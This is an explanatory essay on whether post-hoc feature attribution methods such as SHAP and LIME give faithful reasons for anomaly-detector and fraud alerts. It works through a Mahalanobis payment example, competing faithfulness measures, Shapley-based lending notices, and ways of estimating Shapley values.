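# Whether post-hoc feature attributions give faithful reasons for anomaly detector alerts

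## How does an alert get a reason attached to it?

Anomaly detection means finding the few records in a large set that depart from the usual pattern. Banks use it on payments, security teams on network traffic and server logs, and auditors on accounting entries. The model, called the detector, gives each record an anomaly score, or a fraud score if its developers trained it on known frauds. A record whose score passes a threshold becomes an alert. A bank then either blocks the payment or sends it to a person for review.

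Most detectors output only a score. According to Diop's *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), the usual remedy is to add a second method that produces a post-hoc explanation by querying the finished detector again, up to thousands of times for one record, and estimating from the outputs which features were responsible. Such methods are now common in finance. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method and 64% used Shapley additive explanations (SHAP). Those figures cover every use of AI; 33% of respondents used it for fraud detection.

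Many of these firms did not build the models they run. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a later survey by the same two regulators, which about 100 firms completed. According to the report, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms claimed a deep knowledge of those systems. Staff at such a firm may learn nothing more about how the detector works than the reason printed beside an alert, so it matters whether that reason matches what produced the score.

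### One payment, from purchase to reviewer

*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes the usual steps for processing a card payment at an online shop. Software first turns the raw transaction into features. Some are plain facts, such as the amount, and others are running summaries, such as the number of times someone has used the card in the last hour. The detector turns the features into a score. Hand-written rules then determine whether to accept the payment, decline it, or alert an analyst. A rule may use the score (accept anything below 0.5) or the features directly (alert on any amount above a risky level), and when rules conflict, the one with the highest priority applies.

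An explanation of the score therefore covers only the alerts that the score caused. If a rule about large amounts stopped the payment, the detector may have scored it low, and explaining that score would not explain the alert. The threshold can also depend on other payments. The card system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) aims to raise a small, fixed number of alerts each day, so whether a payment raises an alert depends partly on what else came in that day. A list of the payment's own features leaves this out.

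The explanation comes after the score, sometimes well after. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, timed SHAP on a single card transaction. For one common type of detector, it took 39 seconds with a comparison set of 600 records and 319 seconds with 4,000. That is too slow for a payment system. The design in *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) keeps its response time under 50 milliseconds by running SHAP only on payments that have already crossed the threshold. Models built from decision trees allow a much faster exact calculation, which *ChequeMark* (2026), a framework for deposit fraud, uses to produce explanations during scoring. A large language model then rewrites the numbers in plain language, so the fraud officer reads a paraphrase of the computed explanation.

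The last step is review, though the reviewer may not be the first person to hear of the alert. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the bank contacts the customer, and fraud specialists take over if the customer does not respond. Alerts that the specialists have no time for go into a backlog or get dropped. *FAA Framework* (2025), on automating card-fraud investigations, notes that banks usually feed the verdicts back as new rules or training data. If a misleading reason sways a reviewer, the error can therefore end up in the next version of the detector.

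### How detectors arrive at a score

Each tree in an isolation forest picks a feature at random, splits the records in two at a random value of that feature, and repeats this within each part until a record is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit. Unusual records take fewer splits to isolate than records with many similar neighbours. The detector averages each record's path length, which is the number of splits, over all its trees (Psychoula and colleagues used 100) and converts the average into a score that is higher for shorter paths. The standard formula is 2 to the power of −h/c, where h is the record's average path length and c is the average expected for the sample size used to build each tree.

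An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. It usually passes each record through a narrow middle layer, which prevents it from simply copying the values and makes it rely on regularities in the training data. Because most of that data is normal, the network reproduces normal records well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, typically the average squared difference between the input and output values.

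Some distance and density methods measure how far a record is from its nearest neighbours. Others estimate a probability density, which is high where normal records are common and low where they are rare, and flag the records with the lowest values. The Mahalanobis distance, which also belongs to this family, measures how far a record lies from the average, adjusting for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features.

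To build a supervised fraud classifier, a bank labels the past transactions that customers disputed or analysts confirmed as fraud, then trains a model to tell them from the rest. The output is typically a probability of fraud between 0 and 1. One popular method is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The Bank of England found that it made up 32% of all reported AI use cases in 2024. Where labels exist, supervised models usually work better. Aparício and colleagues remark that unsupervised outlier detection, which uses no labels, often performs much worse on fraud. On the public card data that Psychoula and colleagues used, gradient boosting reached an AUC of 0.709 and an isolation forest 0.553. The AUC is the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random legitimate payment, so guessing would give 0.5.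 Unsupervised detectors are still used because labels are scarce, slow to arrive, and unavailable for new kinds of fraud.

Unsupervised detectors are also harder to explain. Asking why a classifier gave a payment a high score has a fairly definite meaning, namely which features made the payment look more like past fraud than like past legitimate payments. An unsupervised detector has no fraud class to compare with. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) point out in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* that only normal behaviour is well defined in this setting, while anomalies vary greatly and few are known in advance. The detector's score measures how far a record departs from normal data, but not what the record resembles instead.

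To measure what a feature contributed, an explanation method has to replace its value with a stand-in, called the reference. For image models, the reference is often an all-black picture. Psychoula and colleagues found no comparable universal reference for fraud, and the choice of reference affected the explanation for most of their models. With the isolation forest, the list of important features stayed mostly the same but its order changed.

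Detectors also differ in how they define normal. In *Analyzing Shapley Additive Explanations to Understand Anomaly Detection Algorithm Behaviors*, Levy, Saves and colleagues (2026) ran 14 unsupervised detectors on 16 datasets. For each pair of detectors, they divided the number of records that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. This ratio averaged 0.76 for the most similar pair and 0.25 for the least similar. The reason for an alert is therefore relative to one detector's definition of normal, and another detector might not have flagged the same record.

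### A payment that is odd only in combination

Suppose a bank's detector uses two features: the amount of a payment, *a*, and the customer's usual spending, *b*. The bank has standardised both, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0 is average and 2 is two standard deviations above average. In normal data the correlation between them is 0.9, since people who spend a lot make large payments. The detector's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

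score = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19

The 1.8 is twice the correlation, and the 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². With no correlation, the formula would be *a*² + *b*². The bank sets its threshold at 9.21, which 1% of normal records exceed if the normal data follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

A payment with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 scores 4/0.19, or 21.05, which raises an alert. Only about one normal record in 37,000 scores that high. Yet neither value is extreme for its own feature. The customer's usual spending is average, and roughly one normal payment in 44 is at least this large. If the same payment had come from a customer with *b* = 2, it would have scored 4.21 and raised no alert.

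The combination of the two values is unusual. Among customers with average spending, payment amounts have a standard deviation of only 0.44, and this payment is about 4.6 standard deviations above what such a customer normally pays. The detector responded to a relation between two features, so it is not obvious which one a faithful explanation should name. Many explanation methods have to express that relation as one number for *a* and another for *b*.

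### Three kinds of reason

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its share of one record's score. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to average what each feature adds across all combinations of the others. LIME fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs on altered copies of the record and uses that model's weights as the attributions.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the record that would not have raised the alert. For example, if the payment above had an amount of 1.3 and the same usual spending, its score would have stayed below the threshold.

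Extracted rules come from a surrogate, a simple model trained to copy the detector's outputs. The rules are often ranges of feature values, as in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026). A rule covering the example payment might be "alert if the amount is above 1.8 and usual spending is below 0.4".

Some detectors need no second method to explain an alert. Diop's own detector, WAND, looks for directions in the data along which a record sticks out and derives the attribution from those directions. This explanation is native because it comes from quantities the detector already computes.

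### Who reads it

An analyst with a queue of alerts wants to know where to look first and whether the case is worth pursuing. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) bases its measure of explanation quality on this need, revealing features one at a time and counting how many an analyst must see before confidently recognising a true anomaly. A customer whose card failed wants to know why, and what would make the payment go through. A model validator, who checks the detector before and during use, wants to know whether it relies on sensible features or on some accident of the training data. An auditor, perhaps months later, wants to know whether the reason on file accurately describes why the system acted. Security teams group the readers differently; *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (2022) lists developers, defence practitioners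 and investors, and suggests that a visual summary may be enough for investors.

An explanation that points to the right feature can help an analyst even if the detector scored the record for some other reason. The validator and the auditor need the detector's actual reason, because they are judging the detector.

### What moved the score, what is wrong, and whether it is fraud

Post-hoc methods address only what moved the score, but a single line of explanation can seem to also show what is wrong with the record and whether it is fraud.

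In the example, the score is high because the amount and the usual spending do not fit together. The amount could be wrong because someone typed an extra digit, or the usual spending could be wrong because the bank's profile of the customer is out of date. The score is 21.05 either way. Both values could also be correct, since a customer of average habits who buys a sofa can produce exactly the same record as a thief with a stolen card number.

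Siddiqui and colleagues illustrate this gap with an employee whose heavy copying and printing is statistically unusual but has a harmless explanation. They also raise a less obvious case, in which a detector flags a real threat for reasons unrelated to what makes it a threat. An accurate account of the score would then direct the analyst to the wrong features. Similarly, in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022), an algorithm explains the prediction, and a human expert then has to work out a diagnosis from that explanation.

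Written reasons tend to mix explanations of the detector's score with facts about the account and allegations of crime. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes a format for the suspicious-activity reports that US banks file. In its worked example, a SHAP value of 0.31 for the transaction amount leads to the statement that a payment of $842 is 5.2 times the account's seven-day mean of $162, and then to a category, structuring or money laundering. The SHAP value is about the score. The ratio is a fact about the account and would be true even if the detector had not used it. The category is an allegation that neither the SHAP value nor the ratio establishes. Attributions may not even separate one kind of fraud from another. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*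 (2026) reports that distinct types often had overlapping SHAP values.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a case in which a classifier and an AI agent disagreed. The classifier gave a transaction a fraud probability of 0.677, and the two largest SHAP attributions, for the destination account's opening balance and an autoencoder's reconstruction error, both pointed towards fraud. The reconstruction error is itself an anomaly score, so giving it as a reason still leaves that score to be explained. The agent investigating the case concluded that it was not fraud, because the nearest legitimate case on file was much closer, at a distance of 0.014, than the nearest fraudulent one, at 0.072. A fixed rule then passed the disagreement to a human reviewer. Whatever the reviewer decided, the attributions could still have accurately explained why the classifier produced 0.677.

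## What would make such a reason faithful?

A reason for an alert is faithful if it accurately represents how the detector behaves on that record. Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation loses information because it approximates the model, so there will always be some records on which the two differ. They suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model or region of the data.

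"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", which is hard to identify in a detector. An isolation forest has a path through each of its trees and an autoencoder has layers of weighted sums, but neither translates directly into a short list of features. Most tests therefore use only the detector's behaviour. The evaluator changes the record, queries the detector again, and checks whether the score moves as the explanation implies.

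### Plausible, stable, useful, correct

Plausibility is how convincing a reason looks to a person. Suppose a bank trains a language model on old case notes to write a reason for each alert. The language model writes "large payment to a new payee" because analysts often wrote that, but the detector had reacted to the time since the last login. This reason is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst outcome where an explanation has legal consequences. They also argue that people should not grade faithfulness, since anyone able to do so would already understand the model being explained, and that a test should not depend on the correct labels, because false alarms have reasons too.

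Measurements also show that one explanation can match human judgment better than another yet be less faithful to the model. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared explanations of text classifiers with words that people had marked as evidence. On movie reviews, the classifier's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each word, agreed with the human marks better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the words with the highest attention weights.

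Stability is how little a reason changes across repeated runs or similar records. A system that prints "unusual amount" on every alert is perfectly stable but uninformative. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) likewise notes that a constant explanation is the least sensitive to small changes in the record.

Explanations that differ between similar records can still be faithful, though some researchers treat this instability as evidence of unfaithfulness. They assume that if a model gives similar outputs for similar records, it must have reached those outputs in similar ways. But a tree-based detector might check the country for payments above $1,000 and the number of recent purchases for smaller ones. Payments of $999 and $1,001 could then get the same high score through different branches, and faithful reasons for them would differ. *Incorporating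 Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites a similar warning against building faithfulness tests on this assumption. Disagreement between two runs of an attribution method on the same record is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because the detector has not changed and at least one of the explanations must be off. Stability and faithfulness are still related. Yeh and colleagues found that moderately smoothing an explanation usually made it both more stable and more accurate about score changes.

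A reason is useful if it helps its reader do a job, but a useful reason may not be faithful. A tool could list random but sensible-looking payment details when an alert is genuine, and random technical fields when it is a false alarm. Analysts would learn to pursue the alerts with sensible-looking details and would work faster, although none of the reasons had anything to do with the score. This adapts an example that Jacovi and Goldberg invented to show why better human performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

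A faithful reason can also be false about the world. If a time-zone error records a lunchtime payment as made at 3 a.m., and the detector flags it because of the hour, then "made at 3 a.m." is the faithful reason. Changing it to "made at noon" would make it true but unfaithful. Faithfulness is also separate from the detector's accuracy. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared records that all the tested models got right with records that they all got wrong, across 32 datasets. Explanation quality did not always follow the models' accuracy, and seemed to depend more on the dataset's complexity and how its features were distributed.

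### Three measures

Write *s*(*x*) for the detector's score on record *x*. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, treats an attribution as a forecast. The evaluator subtracts some amounts *I* from the record's features, multiplies each amount by that feature's attribution *φ*, and adds up the results to get a predicted fall in the score. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and the observed fall:

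infidelity = average of [ *φ*·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)) ]²

On this measure, an explanation does well if it predicts the size of the score changes, and 0 is perfect. Despite its name, the measure is unrelated to surrogate fidelity. Here an attribution is a rate per unit of the feature.

The payment with an amount of 2 and usual spending of 0 has a score of 21.05. Lowering the amount by 1 cuts the score by 15.79, and raising the usual spending by 1 cuts it by 13.68. Attributions of 15.79 for the amount and −13.68 for usual spending predict both changes exactly, so an evaluator who tries only those two changes gets an infidelity of 0. Making both changes at once cuts the score by 20.00, but the attributions predict a cut of 29.47. If the evaluator gives all three changes equal weight, no pair of attributions can bring infidelity below about 10, because the effect of changing one value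 depends on the other.

The choice of input changes can also determine which attribution method scores best. Yeh and colleagues showed that several well-known methods each minimise infidelity for a particular set of changes. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, minimise it for one such set, so no method can score better than Shapley values when an evaluator uses that set.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two measures, which apply to a list of named features, *R*:

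sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

Despite the name, low sufficiency is good, because it means the named features are nearly enough to produce the score by themselves. Comprehensiveness is a deletion test, and a high value is good because it means the score falls sharply when those features are removed. A list can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a payment has two features that would each have produced the high score alone, a reason that names only one of them is sufficient but not comprehensive.

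DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, where an evaluator can delete words. A payment must have an amount, so the evaluator has to substitute a reference value, and that choice can determine which feature is the ideal reason. If the reference for the example payment is the average record, with both features at 0, replacing the amount lowers the score to 0 and replacing usual spending doesn't change it. "Amount" is then the ideal reason, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 21.05. If the reference is instead a big spender making a typical payment, with both features at 2, replacing the amount doesn't change the score and replacing usual spending lowers it to 4.21. "Usual spending" is then the ideal reason, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 16.84.

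### One requirement, incompletely specified

The measures can contradict each other even when the evaluator keeps the reference fixed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small artificial model. The model has four on/off features, and the record being explained has all four on and scores 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three candidate explanations. The named reasons in each are the two features with the largest attributions.

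| Attributions to features 1–4 | Named reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best. Infidelity ranks the first explanation above the second, sufficiency ranks the second above both the first and the third, and comprehensiveness ranks the third above the second. The measures disagree because the features interact. Feature 1 has the largest effect when the other three are on, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. The model is otherwise well behaved, since switching a feature on never lowers the score.

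Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such disagreement. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, they might be measuring one quantity with different errors, or they might share a requirement that leaves some choices open. They favour the last explanation. To support it, they rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in three choices:

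- **Which comparisons to make.** An evaluator can replace features one at a time or in groups, and with average values or values from a record near the threshold.
- **What counts as agreement.** The explanation might have to predict the size of each change, or the score might have to fall when the evaluator replaces the named features, or hold steady when the evaluator replaces the others.
- **How to combine the results.** Most of the eight measures take an average, and one uses a correlation.

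More careful measurement would not make the eight agree, because the formulas define different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues also argue, without relying on the formulas, that accuracy requires a definite claim to check, and a list of features alone is not one. "Amount and new device" could mean that the score would fall without these two features, or that these two would be enough for a high score. Both readings are reasonable, and one can be true while the other is false.

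The idea has a precedent in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They studied text systems in which one component selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component sees nothing else. But when Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected words, it predicted the output of three such systems with 52% to 63% accuracy on a two-way sentiment task, where chance is 50%. This shows that the selection can carry information about the decision in a form that no reader would think to look for, though it does not prove that the systems used the positions.

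The case for a single shared concept is weaker than the case for the three open choices. Shanklin and colleagues include only measures that query a fixed model and compare its scores, so it is unsurprising that all eight share a behavioural standard. They leave out the view that a faithful reason must match the detector's internal computation, and they acknowledge this limit. The three choices remain open for anyone who tests explanations by changing inputs.

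### A notice that leaves out the biggest fix

Their main example comes from lending, where US law requires lenders to give applicants notice of the principal reasons for a refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a model predicts default, and four factors raise the log-odds of default for one applicant. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.) A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

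The Shapley value of a factor is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Short history contributes 0 if it is added before high credit use and 4 if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so short history has a Shapley value of 2. High credit use also has a value of 2, for the same reason.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
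|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The same could happen with a fraud alert if, for example, a new device and a new delivery address were suspicious only in combination.

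The Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to 9.5, the total the four factors contributed, while the last column adds up to 13.5 because it counts the joint effect twice. The other measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, do not settle the matter either, because they can rank the same two notices differently. A notice that names delinquency and short history scores better on comprehensiveness than the notice above, because removing its two factors lowers the log-odds by 7 rather than 5.5. It scores worse on sufficiency, because keeping only its two factors preserves 3 of the 9.5 rather than 5.5.

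Ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone can also fail. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, even though together they fully explain the penalty. If the penalty were 4, the Shapley values would be 2 and 2, as in the first case. An applicant who saw only those numbers could not tell whether fixing one problem would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

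### Does the disagreement make faithfulness unusable?

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that faithfulness is "not always a sensible design goal". They studied graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items, such as accounts connected by transfers. They proved that, for one broad class of these networks, a perfectly faithful explanation is completely uninformative.

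That result depends on a strict definition of faithfulness, under which no change outside the explanation may affect the output. The proof also does not cover networks that first select part of the graph and then use only that part. Under the strict definition, a faithful reason for a Mahalanobis detector's alert would have to list every feature, since every feature can affect the score. This is a good argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

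In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four common fidelity measures and concluded that such measures are not reliable enough for real use. They trained decision trees on simple synthetic images and read an explanation directly from each tree by recording which pixels it tested to reach its output. None of the measures gave these explanations a perfect score. One of them, the correlation between attributions and observed score changes, averaged 0.79 for images with a black background and 0.30 for images with a textured one, where 1 is perfect. Average infidelity rose from 6 to 86 million.

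Part of this failure may come from the test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted each pixel by an impurity criterion used to build the tree, rather than by how much the pixel changed the output for that image. A measure that tests whether attributions predict score changes should give those weights a low score, even if the list of pixels is right. The drop on textured backgrounds is harder to dismiss. Replacing pixels there produces images unlike any in the training data, so the measures then depend on how the model responds to such images.

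Researchers can also test the faithfulness measures themselves, which would make little sense if faithfulness were an empty idea. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best on this test. However, the test compared real explanations with random ones, so a measure could do well on it and still not help in choosing between SHAP and LIME.

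Some explanations are so bad that a suitable measure can detect them whatever their intended use. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues found graph neural networks whose explanations had nothing to do with how the networks reached their outputs (*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, 2026). Most existing measures could miss the problem, but a new one reliably detected it. Using several measures helps only if they work differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that measures with similar mechanisms tend to rank explanation methods alike, so their agreement may reflect the shared mechanism more than the quality of the explanation.

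### Does a stated purpose settle the choice?

The purpose of an explanation partly determines which reference it should use. Shanklin and colleagues argue this for lending notices. An applicant wants to know why the lender said no instead of yes, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. By the same reasoning, a customer whose payment the bank blocked needs a comparison with a similar payment that would only just have gone through.

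The purpose of a notice does not settle how to treat interactions between factors. If "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility, that supports Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors and so avoid counting it twice. The aim of helping applicants find errors supports looking at what each correction would achieve, but this approach fails when either of two factors is enough for the decision, because correcting only one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues leave this open. Some of the difficulty comes from requiring each reason to be a single factor. A notice could give "short credit history together with high credit use" as one reason, though it would also have to state whether fixing one of them is enough.

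Most alerts also serve several purposes. The same line of text may go to an analyst, a customer and eventually an auditor, who would not all choose the same comparison. Whoever runs the evaluation therefore has some freedom in choosing the comparison, and may have an interest in the result. The 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues proves that changing only the permitted alterations can move a faithfulness score across its whole range, and warns that banks and other providers could withhold these settings to make their explanations look better. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution is free of assumptions, so anyone who publishes one should report its assumptions.

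A statement such as "our explanations are 90% faithful" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. A bank could instead report that, in 90% of alerts, replacing the two features named in the explanation with values from the customer's own recent payments brought the score below the threshold. This specifies the replacement values, the test for agreement and how results are combined across alerts, so an auditor with access to the detector could repeat the test.

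## How does SHAP divide an anomaly score among features?

SHAP applies the averaging from the lending example to an anomaly detector. It treats a record's features as jointly producing the score, much as employees jointly produce a company's profit.

Write *v*(S) for the score when the features in a set S keep the record's own values and the rest are absent. Start with no features, add them one at a time until all are present, and credit each one with the change in *v* when it joins. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. The example payment has two features, the amount *a* and usual spending *b*, so there are only two orders:

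share of *a* = ½[*v*(*a*) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(*a*,*b*) − *v*(*b*)]

share of *b* = ½[*v*(*b*) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(*a*,*b*) − *v*(*a*)]

With *d* features there are *d*! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison, because the change that feature *i* makes depends only on which features are already present. If those features form the set S, they can arrive in |S|! orders, and the features that come after *i* can arrive in (*d* − |S| − 1)! orders. Grouping the repeats gives the usual formula for the Shapley value:

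*φᵢ* = sum over every S without *i* of [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S and *i*) − *v*(S) ]

Within one order, the changes add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none), since each step starts from the score where the last one ended. The attributions are averages of these changes across orders, so they always add up to the same total, the record's score minus the reference score, *v*(none). SHAP divides this whole difference regardless of the alert threshold, including the part below 9.21 that would not have raised an alert.

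Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and called this adding-up property local accuracy. They proved that only the Shapley formula satisfies it along with two other conditions. The first is that an absent feature gets zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features.

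The proof takes *v* as given. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that every version of SHAP satisfies the conditions for its own *v*. The conditions therefore cannot determine which *v* to use. That choice depends on what it means for a feature to be "absent".

### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

The simplest substitute for an absent feature is its value in a fixed reference record. With each of the two reference records from the previous section, a single feature gets all the credit. The amount gets 21.05 with the average record, (0, 0), and usual spending gets 16.84 with the big spender, (2, 2).

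For this kind of detector, the attributions can be computed without going through the sets. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) proved that, with the mean as reference, they follow directly from the record and the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the example, the amount gets *a*(*a* − 0.9*b*)/0.19 and usual spending gets *b*(*b* − 0.9*a*)/0.19. The second expression is 0 whenever *b* is 0, so a feature at exactly its average value gets no credit, however badly it fits with the other features.

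Another option is to take the missing values from a set of real records, called background rows, and average the resulting scores. Researchers call this interventional or marginal SHAP. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that it gives the same result as calculating attributions with each background row as the fixed reference and averaging them.

Across normal data, *b* averages 0 and *b*² averages 1, so keeping the amount at 2 and drawing usual spending at random gives an average score of (4 + 1)/0.19, or 26.32. This is higher than the alert's score because some draws pair the large payment with a customer who spends less than average, an even more unusual combination. Restoring the true value of *b* then lowers the score, which is why usual spending gets a negative attribution.

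Conditional expectation replaces missing features with values that normally occur with the known ones. Customers who make payments of 2 have usual spending of about 1.8, with a variance of 0.19. The detector's formula is equivalent to *a*² + (*b* − 0.9*a*)²/0.19, so the expected score given only the amount is 4 + 1, or 5. Given only usual spending, it is 0 + 1, or 1.

| | Fixed reference (0, 0) | Background rows | Conditional expectation |
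|---|---|---|---|
| *v*(none) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *v*(*a*) | 21.05 | 26.32 | 5 |
| *v*(*b*) | 0 | 5.26 | 1 |
| *v*(*a*,*b*) | 21.05 | 21.05 | 21.05 |
| Attribution to amount | 21.05 | 20.05 | 11.53 |
| Attribution to usual spending | 0 | −1.00 | 7.53 |

For instance, the amount's conditional attribution is ½(5 − 2) + ½(21.05 − 1) = 11.53. All three columns are correct Shapley values for the same payment and detector. An analyst who saw either of the first two columns would look only at the amount, but would also check the customer's profile if shown the third.

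A reader can't tell from the name "SHAP" which column to expect. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but to simplify the computation they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which leads to using background rows. The two versions agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, and features in payment data rarely are.

Chen and colleagues think each version is useful. Background rows show which inputs the model's formula responds to, which helps with debugging. Conditional expectations show what information the output depends on, and can credit a feature that the model never uses. They cite a model of mortality risk that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still rated the index as important because it was correlated with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference. This is a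 serious drawback for an auditor who wants to know what the detector did. Background rows have a drawback too, since they involve off-data queries, such as a large payment from someone who hardly spends anything.

Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, so few people in a dataset will be 5.879 feet tall that there is almost nothing to average. Analysts can accept near matches, assume the data follow a bell curve, or train another model to supply the missing values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes the last approach, using models already trained on many tables. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, doubt that such estimates are realistic for anomalies, because anomalies usually lie outside the data used to make the estimates.

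### Estimating the values from fewer queries

A detector with 30 features has more than a billion possible sets S, and with 100 background rows, evaluating each set takes 100 queries. Exact calculation is NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, so no known method avoids the rapid growth in computation for every kind of model. For most detectors, the software has to estimate the SHAP values.

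KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for any type of model, turns the problem into a regression. It gives each feature a switch, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and fits a linear model that predicts *v*(S) from the switches. Each set has the weight

(*d* − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (*d* − |S|) ]

When the regression uses these weights and every possible set, its coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP saves time by sampling sets in proportion to their weights, so it draws very small and very large sets most often. With 30 features, it is almost eight times as likely to draw a set of size 1 as one of size 15.

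Takeishi and Kawahara report that the recommended number of samples in Lundberg and Lee's software is 2*d* + 2,048. For 30 features that is 2,108 sets, or about 211,000 queries with 100 background rows. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of background rows, which helps explain why the SHAP timings by Psychoula and colleagues rose so steeply with a larger comparison set.

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set of features. In practice, this forces the attributions to add up to the score minus the reference score, even if the software has sampled few other sets. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual attributions are accurate.

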